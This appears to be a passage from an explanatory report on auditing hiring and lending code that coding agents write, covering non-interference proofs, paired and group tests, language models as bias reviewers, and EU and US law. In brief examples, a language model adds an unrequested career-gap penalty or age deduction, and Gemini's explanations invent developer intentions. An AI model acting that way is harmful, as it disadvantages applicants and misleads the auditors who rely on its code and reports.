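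The auditor has to define the outcome as who is on the list and in what order. The function returns each successful applicant's whole record, so if the record includes sex, a tool that treats everything returned as the outcome will report that sex reaches it, even if sex affects neither selection nor order. The order of the original file decides ties, so if the file is alphabetical by surname, surnames affect the ranking even though the program never reads a name. The trace reveals this influence, but a search for field names would miss it.

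If an input can never change the outcome, the program satisfies non-interference for that input. The idea comes from computer security, where a program must not leak a secret through its output. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, apply it to fairness by treating the protected attribute as the secret. If P is the program, g₁ and g₂ are two values of the attribute, and u stands for all the other inputs, then non-interference means that

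P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for every g₁, g₂ and u

The counterfactual test checks the same equation only for the pairs that somebody runs, while a proof covers every possible pair. If the program contained the three-point deduction for applicants over 50, an attempt to prove non-interference for age would fail and lead the auditor to the deduction, even if no test record had revealed it.

The original shortlisting program's score depends only on experience, a degree and a career gap. This is enough to prove that two applicants who match on all three get the same score, whatever their sex.

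Longer programs need software to do the proof. Teuber and Beckert examined the German government's program for calculating wage tax, about 1,500 lines of Java with 35 inputs. One input is religion, because the program also calculates church tax. They could not test every combination of inputs, since 21 of the inputs can be any whole number. A tool called Joana showed automatically that religion could not affect the wage tax in any version from 2015 to 2023. Joana works on Java, so an employer with a Python program would need another tool.

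A simple trace can also raise false alarms. If the program deducted three points for age and added them back on the next line, the trace would still link age to the score, even though age had no effect on it.

When a protected attribute affects the decision, Teuber and Beckert measure the size of the effect with what they call fairness spread. For each combination of the other inputs, they take the largest difference the attribute can make to the decision (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), then average these differences, giving common combinations more weight. If 8 in 100 applicants would score between 25 and 27 without the age rule, the rule's spread is 0.08. This figure doesn't depend on how many applicants are over 50, so a rule against a small group has as large a spread as one against a large group.

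A program that satisfies non-interference for sex can still cause harm through career gaps. Teuber and Beckert prove that non-interference gives every group the same chance of each outcome, but only if group membership is statistically independent of the other inputs. To account for proxies, they write assumed causal relationships as extra code and analyze it together with the program. In one invented example, age affects where people live, and location affects their credit score. A loan program that ignored age had a spread of 0.27, while one that used age had a spread of 0.23 because its age rule partly offset the effect of location. Different causal assumptions could reverse this ranking.

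They also tried to allow for justified exceptions, such as a higher credit requirement for people near retirement. A later correction withdraws that part of the paper, because a program could meet the definition even if, within one category, it accepted everyone from one group and rejected everyone from another.

### Running the program on people

Paired records are most useful for inputs that affect the outcome. Researchers usually change a protected attribute, but an auditor can change any input on the list. Adding a career gap to the record of a graduate with six years' experience changes the result from a pass to a fail. Replacing the "yes" for career gap with a blank changes the result back to a pass. These tests show what a rule does to one person, but not how many real applicants it affects.

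To find that out, the auditor runs the program on past applicants or on a realistic sample. In the earlier pool of 200, this would show that women passed at 0.70 times the rate of men. Real records also reveal mistakes that tidy test data hides. For example, if the personnel database stores answers as text, the program reads "no" in the career-gap field as a career gap, because Python treats any non-empty text as true. Everyone who answered "no" loses the five points, and everyone who wrote "none" under degree gains ten.

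Comparing groups requires enough people. If 12 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women pass, the difference may reflect only who happened to apply that month. The comparison also can't show whether the people who passed would do the job well, and it leaves out anyone the job advertisement discouraged from applying.

### Recording who approved each choice

Last, the employer has someone sign each row of the list, and records the date and the version of the code. A row that nobody will sign is a good candidate for deletion. A signature can't prove that the person thought about the choice, but it lets a rejected applicant or a later manager know whom to ask. Each signature covers only one version of the code. A coding agent can rewrite the scoring in minutes, so the employer should rerun the tests after each change and get new approval for any row that differs.

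### Language models as reviewers

Language models can do some of this reviewing. Basha and colleagues asked four of them to find six types of bias in the 784 Python snippets that people had labelled, and to identify the lines responsible. According to the paper's abstract, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 80.14% accuracy, 84.0% precision (the share of its labels that were correct) and 95.7% recall (the share of the true labels that it found). These figures don't belong together. The precision and recall come from the fourth of five versions of the prompt, and none of Gemini's accuracy results is 80.14%. These are the results for the final prompt:

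| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8% | 85.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 82.5% | 68.6% | 80.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 64.4% | 61.2% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 55.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

Gemini's scores probably overstate its accuracy. Basha and colleagues refined the prompt using 600 of the snippets they then scored it on. Every snippet also had a biased name or comment, so a reviewer could get the label for those right by applying it every time. On the harder types, Gemini's precision was 74.5% for cutoffs and 72.0% for rules that favour or disadvantage a group, and almost all its proxy labels were wrong.

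The larger problem is that the test contained no unbiased programs, so it can't show how often a reviewer raises a false alarm about one. That rate matters a great deal when few programs are biased. As an illustration, suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs (5%) are biased, and that a reviewer with 95.7% recall finds 48 of them:

| Assumed false alarms among the 950 unbiased programs | Biased programs flagged | Unbiased programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that are biased |
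|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 10 | 83% |
| 5% | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| 18% | 48 | 171 | 22% |

If half the programs in its test were biased, a reviewer with 84% precision would wrongly flag 18% of the unbiased ones. If only 5% of programs were biased, about four in five of the same reviewer's warnings would be wrong. Checking the 219 flagged programs would still be much less work than checking all 1,000, but this helps only if people don't start ignoring the warnings.

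Basha and colleagues also found that Gemini's explanations sometimes attributed intentions to developers without evidence in the code, so an auditor shouldn't copy a model's explanation into the list as the reason for a rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and newer ones probably review code better, but a fair test of them would also have to include unbiased programs.

### Auditing trained models

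A machine learning pipeline is harder to audit because the file with the code doesn't contain the rules.

| Step | Readable rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| List the choices | The weights are in the file | The auditor also needs the trained weights, the past data and the outcome the model predicts |
| Trace the inputs | A proof is often possible | Easy for a few weights, difficult for a large model |
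| Run pairs | Works | Works equally well |
| Compare groups | Works | Works, and past outcomes allow a check on accuracy |
| Approve | A person can defend each number | A person can defend the data and the target, but rarely each weight |

Teuber and Beckert leave tools for machine learning to future work. A small predictor can still be checked without them. Anyone can read the four weights in the shortlisting pipeline after training and see whether the weight on sex is exactly zero.

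Readable rules can still be wrong, as more than 900 were in Colorado's benefits system. A trained weight at least reflects a pattern in past cases, whereas the rule that gives five points for having no career gap may reflect only what such programs usually look like. For hiring, readable rules still seem better, because past decisions are a poor standard of accuracy and an employer can defend or delete a rule it can read. The case for a trained model is stronger when it predicts something people can measure independently, such as whether a patient has a disease.

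### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or determine eligibility for essential public benefits. Providers (those who develop a system, or have it developed, and put it into service under their own name) will have to manage its risks, examine their data for bias, document the design, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Organizations that use a system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, and public bodies and lenders will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows.

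These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already in service on that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that introduces a shortlisting system in 2026 could therefore use it for years without meeting these requirements, unless a coding agent rewrites it substantially.

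The shortlisting program may not count as an AI system. By definition, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate an output, and the Act's preamble excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons". One argument for including the program is that a language model defined its rules, but the finished program infers nothing and only applies fixed arithmetic. The amended Act does provide for high-risk systems that involve no training on data, and its data-quality rules cover only the test data for these systems. The case for counting a trained pipeline as an AI system is stronger, because it learns its rule from past cases.

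If the program does count, an employer that had it built for its own use would be both the provider and the user. The company behind the language model might have very few obligations. When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally share documentation and known limitations, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use of its system. It is also unclear whether this provision covers a model that only wrote the code.

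The Act also affects the comparison of groups. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include race, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation deleted that paragraph and replaced it with a broader permission, Article 4a, which also covers organizations that use high-risk systems and those that provide or use other AI systems. It is already available, under strict conditions:

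- The data must be strictly necessary, and no other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would work.
- Only authorized people may have access, and other parties may not receive the data.
- The organization must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

An auditor can invent the records for paired tests, so Article 4a would rarely justify using real people's data for them. Article 4a matters more for comparing groups of actual applicants. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer doesn't need Article 4a to check whether fewer women are passing, though the ordinary data-protection rules still apply.

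### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-average scores, by sex and by race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

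This covers only the fourth step of the audit. An auditor who tested the shortlisting program on the pool of 200 would report the ratio of 0.70 for women but wouldn't have to find the career-gap rule that caused it. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the program, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The law also doesn't require a comparison by age, so an audit could miss the age rule.

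The city's rules limit the law to tools for which a computer helps choose the inputs and their weights in order to improve accuracy. A language model chose the inputs and weights in the shortlisting program, but it didn't adjust them against any measure of accuracy, so it is debatable whether the law covers such a program.

### Disparate impact in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its text has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991. Applicants must show that a particular practice has such an impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the applicants can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an effective alternative that does less harm.

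Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact low priority. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which Berry (2026) notes in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* matched the position of other agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House proposals to withdraw its general hiring guidelines and, according to Law360's *EEOC Set To Revoke Guidance On Workers' Criminal History*, its guidance on arrest and conviction records. A model could easily write code that rejects anyone with a conviction, and if the guidance is withdrawn, employers would have less official advice on when such code is lawful.

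In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has cut back Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October 2026. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organization representing the plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) says the changes eliminate or narrow three longstanding protections. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as part of a widening legal battle.

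Even if the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stops bringing disparate impact cases, Title VII remains law, so rejected applicants can still sue under it after filing a complaint with the commission.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, cover any computational process that makes or assists an employment decision. That is broad enough to include the shortlisting program. Employers must also keep the related data for four years. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Its definition of AI resembles the EU's, so it is similarly unclear whether the law covers fixed rules that a model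 wrote.

### The dispute over disparate impact

The FTC objects that a discrimination claim without discriminatory intent exceeds its authority and effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. A company that fears a lawsuit over its pass rates might adjust the results until the rates look safe. This concern is realistic. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few Black candidates had scored high enough, and the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself disparate treatment.

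The classic case for disparate-impact law is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and test scores for better-paid jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without requiring proof that it intended to discriminate. Supporters of disparate-impact law argue that without it, an employer could keep a requirement that served no purpose as long as nobody could prove it was meant to discriminate.

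Generated code strengthens this second argument. When a model adds a career-gap penalty and nobody notices, there may be no human intent to prove. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would leave women who failed because of the penalty without a claim, even if the penalty had nothing to do with the job.

The objection about quotas is weakest when an employer finds an unjustified rule before using the program and deletes it for everyone, and much stronger when the employer changes the results after seeing who passed. Early audits therefore answer only part of the objection, because an employer might still drop a useful requirement that would cost too much to defend in court.

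### Workday and liability for code that a model wrote

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on hiring software, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers process applications. He alleged that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In 2024, the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make it liable along with them.

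In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed against Workday (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday is based in California but had argued that the state's law didn't apply. She replied that this argument would expose the company to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

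More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two filings from 10 November 2026 in which Workday asks the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and that each customer turns on and configures the features. It also argues that, for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

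According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data the parties exchanged contains no ages. Workday also points out that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That is weak evidence either way, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing rejection rates by age would be more informative, and it would require the kind of data that an audit collects.

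The Workday case matters for anyone who supplies screening software, although Workday's product was not written by a language model on request. A consultant who has a coding agent build a shortlisting system and then runs it for employers could face the same argument about agency. The language model's developer is further from the decision, because it supplied the model that wrote the code but had no contact with applicants. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a developer could be liable.

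Using AI-written code doesn't in itself change an employer's liability. Title VII and EU equality law both apply to an employer's practices regardless of who wrote the software. EU law prohibits direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination. Under Title VII, an explicitly discriminatory rule in the code could count as disparate treatment even if nobody at the company wanted it. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the absence of a malicious motive doesn't make an openly discriminatory policy neutral. An employer that had never read the code might argue that it had not adopted such a policy. Courts have not yet tested that argument on generated code.

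AI-written code changes what each side can prove. If the employer has no record of why the program contains the career-gap rule, it will have to construct a business justification after someone sues. Applicants must normally identify the particular practice that harmed them, and if the code is readable, they could point to the line that awards the five points. With a trained model, they may have to argue that its parts can't be separated. If they show this, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.
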